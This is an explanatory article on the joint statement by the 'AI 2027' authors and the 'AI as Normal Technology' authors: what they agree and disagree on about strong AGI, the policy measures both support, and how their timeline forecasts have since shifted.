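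Members of the AI Futures Project published "AI 2027" in April 2025, the same month that "AI as Normal Technology" appeared. "AI 2027" is a scenario in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. That July, Kapoor and Thomas Larsen, a co-author of "AI 2027", attended a workshop at CSET with the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. They spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a joint statement, which both groups revised. Asterisk published it in November as "Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology".

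The statement uses "strong AGI" for AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply. It lists 11 points of agreement, several of which leave an important difference:

| What both sides accept | What they still dispute |
|---|---|
| AI is a normal technology until strong AGI, and strong AGI within a decade would not be normal | Whether laboratories can build it without slow feedback from the real world |
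| AI will probably soon match experts on most existing benchmarks | How far benchmark scores overstate AI's usefulness |
| Alignment is unsolved and should not be the only defense | Whether other defenses would work against superhuman AI |
| Present AI should not control critical systems | Whether people could safely hand over control later |
| Rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous | Whether rapid improvement is likely |

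Both groups also support independent audits, stronger whistleblower protection, more technical expertise in government, and the gradual spread of AI through the economy. They want information about new capabilities and safety incidents to reach the public quickly. Such openness is hard to reconcile with the secret national project Aschenbrenner proposed.

The statement doesn't settle whether governments should restrict open models, control chip exports or pause development, and the two sides' different expectations matter most for these policies. But the agreed measures would be useful under any of the three policies in the example. Narayanan and Kapoor think that if governments can't manage even these measures, there is little hope for the much more radical ones that people worried about superintelligence want.

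In RAND's *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that people can benefit from AI only if they keep meaningful control over their lives and competing powers remain reasonably stable. Few people on either side would reject those aims, but agreeing on them doesn't settle how fast to develop AI.

### How the two sides have changed their views

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved in both directions. When "AI 2027" came out, its authors' median dates for strong AGI were 2028 for Daniel Kokotajlo and 2031 for both Eli Lifland and Larsen. By the joint statement, the dates were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2035 for Lifland and 2033 for Larsen. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised the figure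 to about 75%.

The AI Futures Project then began to expect faster progress. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a leading company's programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the forecasts slightly again in August. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario's prediction. The joint statement had said that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, but the AI Futures Project now thinks something very similar to strong AGI could well arrive before 2028, so that agreement no longer holds.

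Its policy proposals have also become more specific. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 through a verified slowdown by the United States and China. Several companies in several countries would develop AI slowly and publish nearly everything except their model weights. Spreading development this way partly addresses Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about concentrated power, but a verified slowdown would still need much more central control than they favor.

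Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their views less. In September 2025 they wrote that self-improving AI was not central to their disagreement with the AI Futures Project, because outside obstacles would still limit its effects. Kapoor and colleagues now want to measure progress toward self-improvement, but they still expect those obstacles to limit its effects. In the joint statement, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that people would outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least another 50 years. They accepted that if strong AGI were developed and deployed within a decade, their view would have failed or stopped being useful.
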